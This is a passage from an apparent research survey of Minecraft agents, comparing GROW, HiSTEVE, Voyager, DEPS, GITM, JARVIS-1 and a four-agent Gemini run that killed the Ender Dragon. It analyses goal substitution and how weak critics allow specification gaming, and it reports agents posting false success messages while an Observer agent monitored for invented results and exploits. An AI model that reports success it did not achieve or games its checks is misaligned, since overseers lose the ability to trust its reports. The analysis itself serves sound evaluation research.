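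Training on the mixture may have mattered more than writing an abstract action first. The OpenHA agent succeeded in 31.9% of combat attempts even when it wrote only key presses, while the model trained only on key presses succeeded in 10.0%.

A chain of action could also help diagnose failures. If an agent is asked for a sheep but writes that it is approaching a cow, the mistake came before any key press. If it writes "sheep" and then hits a cow, the fault is probably in its keyboard and mouse control. Wang and colleagues report success rates and step counts, but do not analyse what the model wrote in failed attempts.

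### Reinforcement learning on a few tasks

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to choose an action format at every step. They call it CrossHA in some places and CrossAgent in others. It first practised on single recorded steps, with a reward of 1 whenever its action matched the player's after conversion into raw inputs, whatever format it had used. It then played whole tasks to maximise

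J = average of (success − λ · number of tokens written)

where success is 1 or 0 and λ sets the price of writing. When hunting a sheep, the trained agent mainly used motion commands to search. It mixed formats while approaching, then relied on grounding and raw key presses to attack.

GROW keeps to key presses and changes how the steps of an attempt share the credit. Step t of an attempt lasting H steps receives

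r_t = γ^(H−t) · R, with γ = 0.995

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a successful attempt of 400 steps, the last step receives 1 and the first receives 0.14. GROW then compares each step with the average over all steps in the group. If half the attempts succeed and all last 400 steps, that average is 0.22, so roughly the first 95 steps of a successful attempt fall below it and become less likely. This pressure may help to explain why the agent was so quick. It took 128 steps on average for embodied tasks, while the fastest earlier agent took 263.

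Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on eight whole tasks, and He and colleagues used it on 30. For their agents, the table gives success rates, in percent, on OpenHA tasks outside those sets. JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA had no reinforcement learning, and their figures cover the whole suite.

| Agent | Embodied | Menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARVIS-VLA | 30.0 | 25.1 | 18.5 |
| OpenHA | 30.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
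| He and colleagues, key presses only | 28.9 | 69.8 | 28.4 |
| He and colleagues, choice of format | 40.0 | 78.8 | 28.4 |
| GROW, before reinforcement learning | 41.9 | 21.3 | 19.8 |
| GROW, after reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 68.2 | 47.5 |

The largest gains are in menus. Choosing between formats explains only part of He and colleagues' gain, because their agent already reached 69.8% with key presses alone. GROW's way of sharing credit also mattered most in menus. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, did nearly as well as GROW on embodied tasks and in combat, but reached only 43.9% in menus. GROW reached 68.4% on the full suite.

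He and colleagues also report that their agent averages 54.6% over the whole suite. That average includes a combat score of 45.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the 28.4% on unseen combat tasks, since the training set had only ten combat tasks. The average of 49.1% on unseen tasks is a safer figure.

The "unseen" tasks were absent from the reinforcement learning, but the recordings used for imitation may have included them. GROW's agent succeeded in 41.9% of the unseen embodied tasks before any reward training, so practice on eight tasks probably made existing skills more reliable. By Shah and colleagues' standard, which allows for a little tuning, some of the earlier failures in menus were not due to a lack of skill. However, the tuning took five days on eight high-end processors, so it only loosely fits that standard.

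Wu and colleagues also tested three skills. When a witch started out of sight, their agent found and killed it in 50.0% of attempts, while JARVIS-VLA and the agent before reinforcement learning never did. Mining obsidian with an iron pickaxe requires keeping the crosshair on one block for a long time. Their agent succeeded in 63.3% of attempts, and the other two never did. When asked to craft a cake from a menu full of irrelevant items, their agent succeeded in 50.0% of attempts, JARVIS-VLA in 40.0%, and the agent before reinforcement learning in 2.0%.

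### A planner above the policy

GROW's agent has no memory and carries out one short task at a time. Making an iron pickaxe from an empty inventory takes many such tasks in the right order. HiSTEVE therefore uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as a planner for the policy, inside a program that Tang and colleagues call a harness.

The planner chooses from a hand-written list of subtask types. Each entry has blanks, such as the item to collect, and specifies when the subtask applies, what success and failure look like on screen, and how long the policy may spend on it. The planner receives the final goal, recent screenshots, a record of progress, relevant memories and the entries that currently apply. It picks one entry, and the harness turns the choice into an instruction.

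The policy works on that instruction until time runs out or a small network predicts that the subtask is complete. The harness then checks the screen before recording a success. If the goal requires six logs and the screen shows two, the harness records that four remain. After a failure, it retries the subtask or requests a new one from the planner. It also stores past attempts, landmarks, and which subtasks must come before others.

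Tang and colleagues tested the system on LongBench, their own set of 14 longer tasks. The agent receives only the final goal, but the researchers defined 49 hidden checkpoints, such as obtaining a required material, to measure partial progress. The table gives the percentage of episodes that reached the final goal.

| Family | Tasks | JARVIS-VLA | OpenHA | HiSTEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource and crafting | Wooden age, stone age, iron tool, glass | 7.1 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
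| Exploration and memory | Cave survey, return to camp, field camp, return to a resource | 5.7 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Recovery | Broken tool, lost item, alternative fuel | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |
| Open-ended | Cooking dinner, lighting, iron ingot | 0.7 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

An "open-ended" task can be completed in several ways but still has a fixed outcome to check. Tang and colleagues take the low score on these tasks as a sign that loosely structured goals are harder. However, the task families also differ in other ways, and their labels are debatable. For example, obtaining an iron ingot counts as open-ended, while making an iron tool, which requires ingots, counts as crafting. Each family has three or four tasks, so one difficult task can lower its score considerably.

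On short tasks, HiSTEVE was weakest at crafting. Its MineStudio scores were 93.3% for mining, 86.7% for killing, 66.7% for crafting and 93.3% for smelting. It averaged 85.0%, compared with 65.0% for OpenHA and 53.3% for JARVIS-VLA. On the 30 tasks selected from the OpenHA suite, HiSTEVE succeeded in 46.0% of embodied attempts, 27.2% of menu attempts and 39.0% of combat attempts. Its average of 37.4% was about the same as the OpenHA agent's 36.8%. Tang and colleagues claim the best results so far on this suite, but their comparison leaves out GROW and He and colleagues' agent, both of which have much higher reported averages on the full set of tasks.

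### What each part contributed

Tang and colleagues also ran HiSTEVE without parts of its training or harness. The first three rows below add stages of training. The last two use the same trained policy and planner model, but in the fourth, each instruction runs for a fixed time.

| Version | MineStudio | OpenHA, 30 tasks | LongBench goals | LongBench checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.4 | 29.5 | 7.1 | 11.9 |
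| With game knowledge | 65.1 | 35.3 | 14.3 | 20.7 |
| With reinforcement learning | 80.7 | 37.7 | 14.3 | 21.9 |
| Fixed time per instruction | 81.2 | 37.8 | 10.7 | 17.9 |
| Full harness | 85.0 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 28.6 |

Training on game knowledge raised the MineStudio score from 50.4% to 65.1%, although the training data contained no key presses. This training probably helped the policy recognise objects and connect them with their names. An agent that mines plain stone when asked for diorite, a speckled grey rock, may be unable to identify diorite, even though it appears to have substituted an easier goal.

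Reinforcement learning added another 15.6 points on MineStudio but left success on long goals at 14.3%. If a long goal were five independent short tasks, raising the success rate on each from 65.1% to 80.7% would have raised success on the whole goal from 12% to 34%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is coordination. They describe attempts in which the policy placed the materials for a recipe but never took out the finished item, so the next instruction began from an unfamiliar state. In other attempts, retries used up the time needed for later steps.

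Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning improved few of the skills that LongBench requires, since it added only 2.4 points on the broader OpenHA tasks. He et al. and Wu et al. obtained much larger gains from reinforcement learning on the OpenHA tasks, and none of the three papers explains the difference.

The full harness raised success on long goals from 10.7% to 25.0% and hardly affected scores on short tasks. It combines better-timed handovers, checks of the screen, memory, retries and replanning, and the experiment does not show which of these mattered. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the same trained policy reached 14.3% in one test without the full harness and 10.7% in another. All the goal scores in the table are multiples of 1/28, which suggests they may come from fairly few episodes.

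### Where the goal is in such a system

The harness did not change the policy's weights, so if the gain is real, the policy already had the skills to reach more of the long goals than it reached under fixed timing. STEVE-1's guidance setting and Dreamer 4's task input had similar effects.

Only the planner receives the long-term goal. The policy gets one short instruction and one frame, so if the instruction is to collect logs, it has no information about whether they are for a pickaxe or a house. The system could therefore fail because the planner chooses subtasks that don't lead to the goal, or because the policy does something other than its subtask. LongBench records the final outcome and the checkpoints reached, which is not enough to distinguish these two failures.

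The list of subtasks also keeps unfamiliar requests from reaching the policy. Tang and colleagues restricted it to subtasks the policy can do, which is sensible engineering but removes many of the situations in which the policy might fall back on an easier goal. Suppose the list has an entry for killing a sheep but none for shearing one, and a user asks for wool without killing the sheep. GPT-4o may interpret the request correctly and still have no entry that expresses it. If it picks the nearest entry, the policy will follow its instruction exactly and kill the sheep. Tang and colleagues do not report a test of this kind, but they could run one by deleting an entry that a goal requires and recording what GPT-4o chooses instead.

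## Voyager and other agents that plan or write code with a language model

HiSTEVE's planner could only choose subtasks from a list that people had written. Other agents leave more to the language model. DEPS, GITM and JARVIS-1 use it to break a user's goal into steps. In Voyager, it chooses the goals and writes the programs that carry out the steps. In October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that four agents that write code this way had killed the Ender Dragon.

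These agents use what the language model already knows about Minecraft, without retraining it. The agent's goal and the subgoals it works out are text in a prompt, so an observer can read them, which is impossible with a policy like VPT.

### How Voyager works

Voyager, which Wang and colleagues built in 2023, starts in a new world and plays without human help. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program for it and judges whether the program worked. If it did, Voyager saves the program for later use. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up project, describes these roles as a curriculum agent, an action agent and a critic, each of which is GPT-4 with a different prompt.

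The curriculum prompt gives GPT-4 a broad aim, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", along with the agent's current state and the tasks it has completed or failed. To keep the early tasks simple, the prompt at first includes only basic information about that state, such as nearby blocks and core items like logs and pickaxes. It adds information about nearby creatures after five completed tasks, and about health, hunger and the time of day after 15. From then on, the cheaper GPT-3.5 also generates questions and answers about the game, such as which ores a sparse jungle contains. GPT-4 replies with one short task, such as mining three logs.

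Voyager uses the action prompt to ask GPT-4 for a JavaScript function that performs the task. The prompt includes ready-made functions, such as one that mines a given block and one that kills a given creature, and the five saved programs that seem most relevant. Voyager runs the new program and collects messages from the game about what happened and errors from the code interpreter. If the task is not complete, GPT-4 uses this feedback to rewrite the program. After four failed rounds, Voyager records the task as too hard and gets another from the curriculum, though it may retry the failed task later.

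The critic receives the task and the agent's state after the program runs. It judges whether the agent succeeded and, if not, suggests what to do. After a success, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and Voyager stores the program under an embedding of that description. For a new task, Voyager searches for the descriptions closest to it.

### One task, from proposal to saved program

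Suppose the curriculum proposes crafting a stone shovel. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the game reports that the agent needs two more sticks for the shovel and two more planks to make the sticks. GPT-4 then adds the missing steps. The new program counts the agent's sticks. If there are fewer than two, it counts the planks, and if there are too few, it cuts an acacia log and turns it into planks. It then makes the sticks and the shovel.

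The critic accepts the result as long as the inventory contains a stone shovel. Voyager saves the program and can call it from later programs that require a shovel, instead of working out the steps again.

A repair can also change the program's goal. When GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, the interpreter reported that there was no such item, and GPT-4 wrote a program for a wooden axe instead. This was sensible, because an axe made from acacia planks is a wooden axe. But the same process could replace a difficult request with an easier one, and the critic would have to detect the change.

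The critic often relies on indirect evidence. In its prompt's examples, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent has killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar counts as proof that it has eaten the requested food. An agent that already had rotten flesh, or wasn't hungry, could pass these checks without doing anything. HiSTEVE's reward for collecting items avoids this problem by comparing the inventory with what the agent had at the start.

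These gaps make specification gaming possible, but Voyager has little incentive to exploit them because no training rewards it for satisfying the critic. The only mistake by the critic that Wang and colleagues describe was missing a success, when it did not accept spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

If the request is again to get wool from a sheep without killing it, a person can read Voyager's code to see whether GPT-4 chose to shear the sheep or kill it. The function `killMob` attacks a creature, while the prompt describes `useOn` as useful for shearing a sheep. The critic, however, receives neither the program nor a list of nearby creatures, so it would have to infer that the sheep was dead from clues such as raw mutton in the inventory.

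### What Voyager achieved

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, with 160 rounds of prompting in each run. It collected 63 different items on average, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals and was the best of three earlier methods they adapted to Minecraft. The other two, ReAct and Reflexion, never collected more than five. All three earlier methods received the instruction to explore and get as many items as possible, but had no curriculum to turn that instruction into concrete tasks.

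The table gives the average number of rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each material, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| First tool | AutoGPT | Voyager without saved programs | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 92 (3 of 3) | 7 (3 of 3) | 6 (3 of 3) |
| Stone | 94 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) |
| Iron | 135 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) |
| Diamond | never | never | 102 (1 of 3) |

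Wang and colleagues report that Voyager made wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT. This figure is imprecise, because AutoGPT's result varied by 72 rounds either way. It is also unclear which runs the figure comes from, because the table shows AutoGPT making iron tools in all three of its runs, but the items listed for one of those runs include no tools.

The researchers then placed Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four goals it had not attempted: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. GPT-4 broke each goal into subgoals, and each attempt could last up to 50 rounds. With its saved programs, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average per goal. Without them, it succeeded in 11 but took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed in all 12 attempts, but succeeded in four when it could use Voyager's programs. The saved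 programs therefore made Voyager faster, but GPT-4 could usually reach the goals without them.

The diamond results show how much the choice of goal matters. When the version without saved programs followed its own curriculum, it never made a diamond tool in 160 rounds. When the researchers asked it for a diamond pickaxe, it succeeded in two of three attempts, within 50 rounds. Chance may explain part of the difference, since there were few runs, but Voyager's curriculum also includes many rounds on other things, such as fishing rods and lightning rods. As with VPT, the agent's behavior without a request is a poor guide to its abilities.

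Wang and colleagues also tested Voyager with parts removed or replaced:

- When a program picked tasks at random from 101 items that Voyager had previously obtained, the number of items fell by 93%. Many of these tasks came up before the agent had what it needed for them.
- Without the critic, the number fell by 73%.
- With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager obtained 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5.
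- Without saved programs, progress tended to level off in the later stages.
- A hand-written list of ten tasks leading to a diamond also did worse than the automatic curriculum. The comparison was not entirely fair, because it counted different items and the list aimed at only one.

Some failures came from gaps in the language model's knowledge. The curriculum sometimes included a "copper sword" or a "copper chestplate" as goals, but neither existed in the game the researchers used. The programs tried to burn cobblestone as fuel and called functions that Voyager did not have. Sometimes GPT-4 could not write a working program.

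Voyager also had some protection from its own mistakes. If it died, it came back to life nearby and, unlike an ordinary player, kept its inventory.

### How free Voyager is to choose

Voyager's prompt considerably limits its choice of tasks. It tells GPT-4 that the next task should be novel but "should not be too hard". It forbids shelters, even at night, because the agent is meant to keep exploring. It also rules out placing, building, planting and trading, because the critic might be unable to confirm from text that the agent had done them properly. *VoyagerVision* notes that the prompt steers the curriculum towards collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

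Voyager therefore tends to choose tasks that it can probably do and that its critic can check. The experiment with random tasks suggests this is a good way to explore. The ban on building is due more to the limits of the check than to a lack of skill, because Voyager built a Nether portal and a house when people either judged the structures by eye or divided the work into smaller steps.

An agent that chooses its own tasks is a poor test of whether agents stick to a goal. If Voyager gives up on a task after four rounds and picks an easier one, it is working as designed. Goal substitution can only happen when someone else has made a request that the agent could abandon. The four goals in the new world were such requests, and the full version of Voyager met all of them, but they called for ordinary items with known recipes.

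### DEPS and the choice among subgoals

*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (DEPS; Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) starts with a goal from the user, such as obtaining a diamond. A language model splits the goal into subgoals, and a separate policy, trained by behaviour cloning, carries them out. When the policy fails at a subgoal, a program describes the situation in words. The language model uses this description to explain the failure, for example that the agent needs a stone pickaxe and has only a wooden one, and then writes a new plan. The original goal remains in the prompt, so a failure should change the plan but not the goal.

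Revising the plan raised the success rate from 28.6% to 79.8% on basic tasks such as making a wooden door, and from 0.6% to 12.6% on a group of tasks that included making an iron sword.

A plan often includes subgoals that can be done in any order, or several ways to get the same thing. Meat, for example, can come from a sheep, a cow or a pig. DEPS chooses between such options with a selector, a network that looks at the current situation and predicts how long each subgoal would take. If μ(g, s) is the prediction for subgoal g in situation s, the selector chooses g with probability

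P(g | s) = exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′, s)), summed over the subgoals g′ that the agent could start now

Suppose the network predicts 2 for killing a sheep and 4 for killing a cow, in its own units. The selector then chooses the sheep 88% of the time. In a savanna, where the trees are acacias, it chooses to chop an acacia rather than look for an oak. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing the subgoal whose text best matched the screen, using MineCLIP or the original CLIP, but this worked less well. An oak on the far side of a canyon closely matches "chop an oak" but takes a long time to reach.

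The selector raised the average success rate over 71 tasks from 39.4% to 48.6%, while the best of the other planners reached 25.8% with the same policy.

The selector is, in effect, designed to favor easier subgoals. This is harmless if every option satisfies the user's request, but the formula depends only on the options and the situation, not on the request. If the planner listed shearing a sheep and killing one as two ways to get wool, the selector would probably choose whichever was quicker, even if the user had asked for the sheep to live. Only the planner can enforce such a condition, by leaving killing the sheep off the list.

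DEPS obtained a diamond in 0.59% of attempts. Wang and colleagues also ran it in a text version of Minecraft, which keeps the recipes and mining rules but needs no policy to move the player. There, it obtained a diamond 50% of the time, so most of its failures in the real game probably came from the policy's lack of skill. Running the same planner with and without motor control helps locate the cause of a failure, but few developers of Minecraft agents have done it.

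### GITM and JARVIS-1

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (GITM; Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of the control problem by using hand-written scripts. It expresses every goal in the same form: an object, a quantity, the materials and tool it requires, and a few sentences of advice. GPT-3.5 fills in this form from crafting recipes and the Minecraft Wiki. Each material and tool then becomes a goal, and the process repeats until it reaches objects with no prerequisites.

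To make a wooden pickaxe, GITM needs three planks, two sticks and a crafting table. The sticks and the table require planks, and the planks require logs, which the agent can collect with its bare hands. It therefore starts with the logs and works up to the pickaxe. For each subgoal, a language model chooses from a short list of actions, such as "explore", "mine" and "craft", and scripts carry them out using data from the simulator about the agent's location and the blocks around it.

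GITM obtained each of 262 items from the Overworld, the game's ordinary world, at least some of the time. Zhu and colleagues left out items that players can get only in special ways, such as by trading with villagers. On the diamond task, GITM succeeded in 67.5% of 10-minute games. The table shows how much each part of GITM contributed, giving each version's success rate in percent over 40 games.

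| Version | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With goals split into subgoals | 67.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| With feedback from the game | 77.5 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| With wiki text and recipes | 100.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| With a memory of successful plans | 100.0 | 95.0 | 67.5 |

Like HiSTEVE's list of subtasks, the standard form limits what a user can ask for. It has no place for conditions such as "without killing a sheep", which would be lost unless GPT-3.5 happened to include them in the advice.

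*JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) returns to a learned policy for controlling the player. Before the agent acts, its language model checks the plan by working through the steps, predicting what the inventory will contain after each one, and looking for missing requirements. This can stop the agent from going underground without enough wood and having to go back to the surface for more. If a step still fails, the model explains the error and revises the plan, as in DEPS.

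JARVIS-1 also remembers plans that worked. It stores each one with the task and a record of what the agent saw at the time, then retrieves plans from similar tasks and situations. If x is the instruction, y is the new plan and z is a remembered plan, the method approximates

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), summed over the most relevant memories z

A memory has more influence when it is more relevant to the instruction. For example, a plan for making a diamond pickaxe helps with making a diamond axe, because the two need almost the same materials.

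Wang and colleagues report that JARVIS-1 can complete more than 200 tasks. They give its success rate for the diamond pickaxe as 6% in one place and up to 12.5% in another, compared with 2.5% for VPT. Like Voyager, JARVIS-1 proposes tasks to itself as practice, and the plans it stores from them help it with the goals that users set.

### Four Gemini agents against the Ender Dragon

None of these agents came close to finishing the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes a run in which four agents killed the Ender Dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Each agent controlled one player and used Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model.

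The agents acted through Mineflayer, as Voyager did. Each one wrote a short JavaScript program, ran it, read the text it returned and wrote the next. Half the programs ran for less than 33.5 seconds. The researchers added a standard pathfinding plugin, but no curriculum, skill library or instructions about strategy. The agents could talk through the game's chat and keep notes in a shared memory. They played the Java Edition on Easy difficulty, in a randomly generated world with cheats off.

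The instructions about the game were a single paragraph. It gave the players the goal of defeating the dragon from the world's starting point and let them decide how to share the work. It also stated that "any means of meeting it within the rules of survival mode is permitted". Faldor and colleagues also gave the agents the longer general instructions they use in every environment. These were to check the results of their actions, build reusable tools, record lessons, report honestly, and pursue the objective rather than exploit flaws in the environment or its evaluation.

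To reach the dragon, players have to find an underground stronghold and activate the portal inside it with Eyes of Ender. They make the Eyes from ender pearls, which tall monsters called Endermen drop, and blaze powder, which comes from monsters in the Nether.

| Time into the run | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | One agent proposes a division of labour |
| 1 hour 42 minutes | The team lights a portal to the Nether |
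| About 5 hours 30 minutes | The team has 15 ender pearls in a shared chest |
| 10 hours 46 minutes | One agent works out where the stronghold is |
| 13 hours 17 minutes | The portal to the End is open |
| About 21 hours | One agent finds a way to stop the dragon from healing |
| 27 hours 14 minutes | The dragon dies |

The agents soon took on different jobs. In the first hours, gyldenia gathered food and supplies, bulicame mined diamonds, janesick made iron tools and auratian prepared the portal. To fight Endermen, which are almost three blocks tall, the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high and attacked from inside, where the Endermen could not follow.

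To find the stronghold, janesick used the fact that an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest one when a player throws it. It threw two eyes from different places, p₁ and p₂, recorded their directions, u₁ and u₂, and solved

p₁ + t₁ · u₁ = p₂ + t₂ · u₂

for the distances t₁ and t₂ at which the two lines cross. The crossing point was 43 metres from the portal room and 1.3 kilometres from the team's village.

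### How the goal survived 605 deaths

The players died 605 times, or about once every 2.7 minutes across the team, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. The server also restarted six times. The agents still kept working towards the dragon for more than a day.

Part of the explanation is that the goal did not depend on any one player or on a short memory, because it was in every agent's instructions. When an agent's record of its recent work grew too long, the agent shortened it, but it had instructions to save unfinished work and next steps in a separate memory first. The team's notes, chests, bridges and portals also remained when a player died. A VPT agent, by contrast, has only a few seconds of memory.

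The agents also recovered one another's items. Auratian once drowned and dropped all 12 Eyes of Ender, which would disappear after a few minutes. Both auratian and janesick sent bulicame the exact location and the deadline, and bulicame collected the eyes with two and a half minutes to spare. After a monster's fireball destroyed another pile of items, auratian wrote a team rule to prevent a repeat, and janesick added the cause and a fix two minutes later.

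The agents sometimes persisted without making progress. They spent nearly 14 hours in the End, where the dragon killed them 69 times. Crystals on tall pillars kept restoring its health, and the team took almost eight hours after opening the portal to work out how to deal with them. Gemini had very probably read about the crystals in its training data, since they are a well-known part of the fight. During this time, the agents had the right goal but used a method that could not achieve it, which is closer to a capability failure than to a wrong goal.

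The solution was for a player to climb each pillar by stacking dirt, then punch the crystal. The team destroyed all ten crystals in 4 hours and 40 minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes later. The player who struck the last blow, bulicame, had 2.5 of 20 health points left.

This is good evidence that agents built on a language model can keep pursuing one goal through a long series of failures, but much weaker evidence that they would do the same for an unusual goal. Many guides explain how to kill the dragon, and they list the steps in roughly the same order. "Do what the instructions ask" and "finish the game as players usually do" would therefore have led to the same behaviour, much as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. A goal that few players pursue, or a game with changed rules, would be a better test.

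### False reports and the Observer

The agents sometimes announced successes that had not happened. A program written by auratian posted a success message in the chat when the action had failed. Two minutes later, auratian corrected it and explained that the message came from "an unguarded script branch", a part of the program that ran without checking the result. One second after burning to death, janesick reported that it was returning with 12 blaze powder. Gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

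The first case looks like a programming mistake, and the cause of the second is less clear. Both can be explained without an intention to deceive. Code written in advance can easily report a result that never happened, and the other agents may then plan around it. Faldor and colleagues present both cases as examples of good correction, but do not report how many false messages went uncorrected.

A fifth Gemini agent, the Observer, followed the run without playing. Its job was to check the players' claims against the records and report any invented results or specification gaming. It found no specification gaming, and neither did the researchers when they reviewed a sample of the logs.

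The Observer was the same model as the players, so it may have shared their blind spots. What counts as gaming is also debatable, since the run allowed any means within the rules of survival mode. The agents read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current phase of behaviour, which no human player can see. When the dragon became stuck, all four players jumped into the void so that the empty End would unload and the dragon would reset. Human players use the same jump as a quick way out, but someone could reasonably call either the reset or reading the dragon's internal state an exploit.

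The evidence for the victory itself is stronger. The server log recorded the achievement the game awards for killing the dragon, and none of the agents' programs used a server command.

It is less certain that the agents had no outside help, because their tools included web search. Faldor and colleagues report that none of the programs made a network request or referred to a web source, and that neither the chat nor the Observer's report mentions one. This does not fully rule out a search, because an agent could have searched the web without using a Minecraft program. Whether one did may not matter much, since Gemini had already learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training.

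Faldor and colleagues list other limits. The game was set to Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on higher settings and hunger cannot kill a player. Mineflayer provides the exact blocks and creatures nearby, even those behind solid rock. They also describe only one run. It was their first attempt, so they did not pick the best of several, but one success cannot show how often the team would win.

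### Two earlier dragon kills

Faldor and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their run was the first in which AI agents completed Minecraft autonomously using only the standard Mineflayer library, without a world scouted in advance or other game-specific tools written by people. The claim to be first depends on these conditions, because two community projects had reported dragon kills shortly before.

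In the first, by the AI Bengineering project, a single agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 killed the dragon on Normal difficulty in September 2026. It chose from 37 ready-made tools for high-level actions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, the run took 3 hours and 56 minutes, and the agent made 388 tool calls and died once, with no human input after the initial prompt. The run cost about $93 at the model's standard rates. The four Gemini players cost about $520 at an introductory price, or $1,040 at the normal one.

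The second project, by a developer named Malde, combined a planner with a separate model that selected actions. It played on Peaceful difficulty, which removes most hostile monsters, in a fixed world of the kind people use for speedruns. A fixed world makes the task easier to prepare for because the developer can find out beforehand where things are.

The Claude agent finished about seven times faster than the Gemini team, on a harder setting and with far fewer deaths. The most likely reason is its tools, in which people had already solved many of the movement, fighting and crafting problems that the Gemini agents had to solve in their own code. If so, most of the 605 deaths came from the difficulty of writing that code, rather than from weakness in how the agents pursued their goal. The two projects also used different models and numbers of players, so a fair test would give the same model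 the 37 tools in one set of runs and only Mineflayer in another.

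## What makes a goal new, and how agents do on new goals

Four Gemini agents killed the Ender Dragon, a familiar goal, in a world that was new to them. Researchers who say that an agent "generalizes" often don't make clear what was new in their test. The table distinguishes seven possibilities, using the example of an agent that has already learned to hunt cows and to shear a sheep when it has shears.

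| What is new | Example | What a success would show |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Shear a sheep in a snowy valley the agent has never seen | The agent copes with unfamiliar scenery |
| The object of a known action | Hunt a pig | It applies the action to whatever the instruction names |
| The combination | Dye a sheep red, then shear it, after learning each step separately | It can join two skills on request |
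| The length of the chain | Shear a sheep starting with no items, so that it first has to find iron and make shears | It keeps to a goal through long preparation |
| The standard of success | Build an attractive pen for the sheep | It does what people want where no simple check exists |
| The rules | Shear a sheep when shears take gold instead of iron | It can work out a new route to the goal |
| The game | Shear an animal in a farming game with other graphics and menus | Its skills do not depend on Minecraft |

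Whether a goal is new also depends on what the agent trained on. Fan and colleagues could list the tasks they had trained their agents on, but nobody can do this for a model pretrained on much of the internet, whose training data probably includes text about red sheep and how to shear them.

### Why a random world does not make a goal new

Minecraft can generate 2^64 different worlds. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the game has far more possible states than the universe has atoms, and presents this as a reason to test general agents in it. But most of these states differ only in where the blocks are. The goal "chop a tree" is the same in all of them, and the same key presses achieve it.

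CoinRun also generates its levels at random, but Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin to expose their agent's wrong goal, because more new levels alone could not have revealed it.

Agents can fail at a familiar goal in a new world. Zheng and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning to hunt sheep, varying the landscape, the equipment, the creatures nearby, and the number of sheep and their distance. Each agent practised on a set of between 100 and 10 million starting situations, and was then tested on the full range. Agents trained on few situations did well on those but much worse on the rest, and it took about 10 million to close the gap. Even then, the agents did not learn to look around when the sheep was behind them, and often went towards some other object.

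There is less evidence on new objects. Fan and colleagues' cow-hunting agent almost always failed to hunt pigs, but it had been trained to leave pigs alone. A cleaner test would be to leave one animal out of training, then name it as the target when a familiar animal is standing beside it.

### Combinations and longer chains

MCU, short for Minecraft Universe, is a test suite of 3,452 "atomic" tasks, each defined by a single goal such as mining stone. The goal stays the same whether the agent has a wooden pickaxe or an iron one, and whether or not it is raining. Zheng and colleagues took the tasks from earlier test suites, the Minecraft Wiki, the game's item data, and brainstorming with players and language models.

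To set up a task, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes game commands that provide what the agent needs. For mining diamonds, the commands supply an iron pickaxe, place diamond ore nearby, and add a few unnecessary items. GPT-4o then checks the commands, which can catch mistakes such as supplying only cows for a sheep hunt. The simulator confirms that they run.

A program makes harder tasks by joining atomic ones with "and" or "or", or by removing the starting items. Because it picks the parts at random, it can produce odd tasks such as "Find melon AND mine lodestone OR craft a wooden pickaxe". An agent that only crafts the pickaxe completes this task on one reading and fails it on another, so some low scores may come from ambiguous instructions.

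GPT-4o also scores the agents. It writes criteria for each task, looks at every 30th frame of the agent's video, and gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of six qualities, including progress on the task, efficiency and creativity. To check these scores, 20 experienced players compared pairs of videos. On the 236 pairs where a player preferred one video, GPT-4o's progress scores predicted the preference with an F1 score of 84.0%, compared with 34.6% for MineCLIP.

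The 91.5% agreement that Zheng and colleagues emphasise is an average over all six qualities, and it excludes pairs that players judged equally good or equally bad, which are probably the hardest to rank. When people rated single videos, their progress ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.78, close to the 0.83 between two people. The automatic scores were least reliable for crafting, where F1 was 62.0%.

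The researchers ran four agents on 30 atomic tasks and five composite ones. The table shows average progress in percent, recalculated from the scores for individual tasks because several of the printed averages do not match those scores.

| Tasks | VPT, early-game | VPT, diamond reward | STEVE-1 | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 75 | 54 | 73 | 68 |
| Mining | 33 | 25 | 54 | 67 |
| Crafting | 41 | 55 | 57 | 48 |
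| Combat | 44 | 28 | 38 | 52 |
| Tool use | 24 | 20 | 22 | 33 |
| Building | 11 | 18 | 22 | 37 |
| Composite | 19 | 34 | 32 | 38 |

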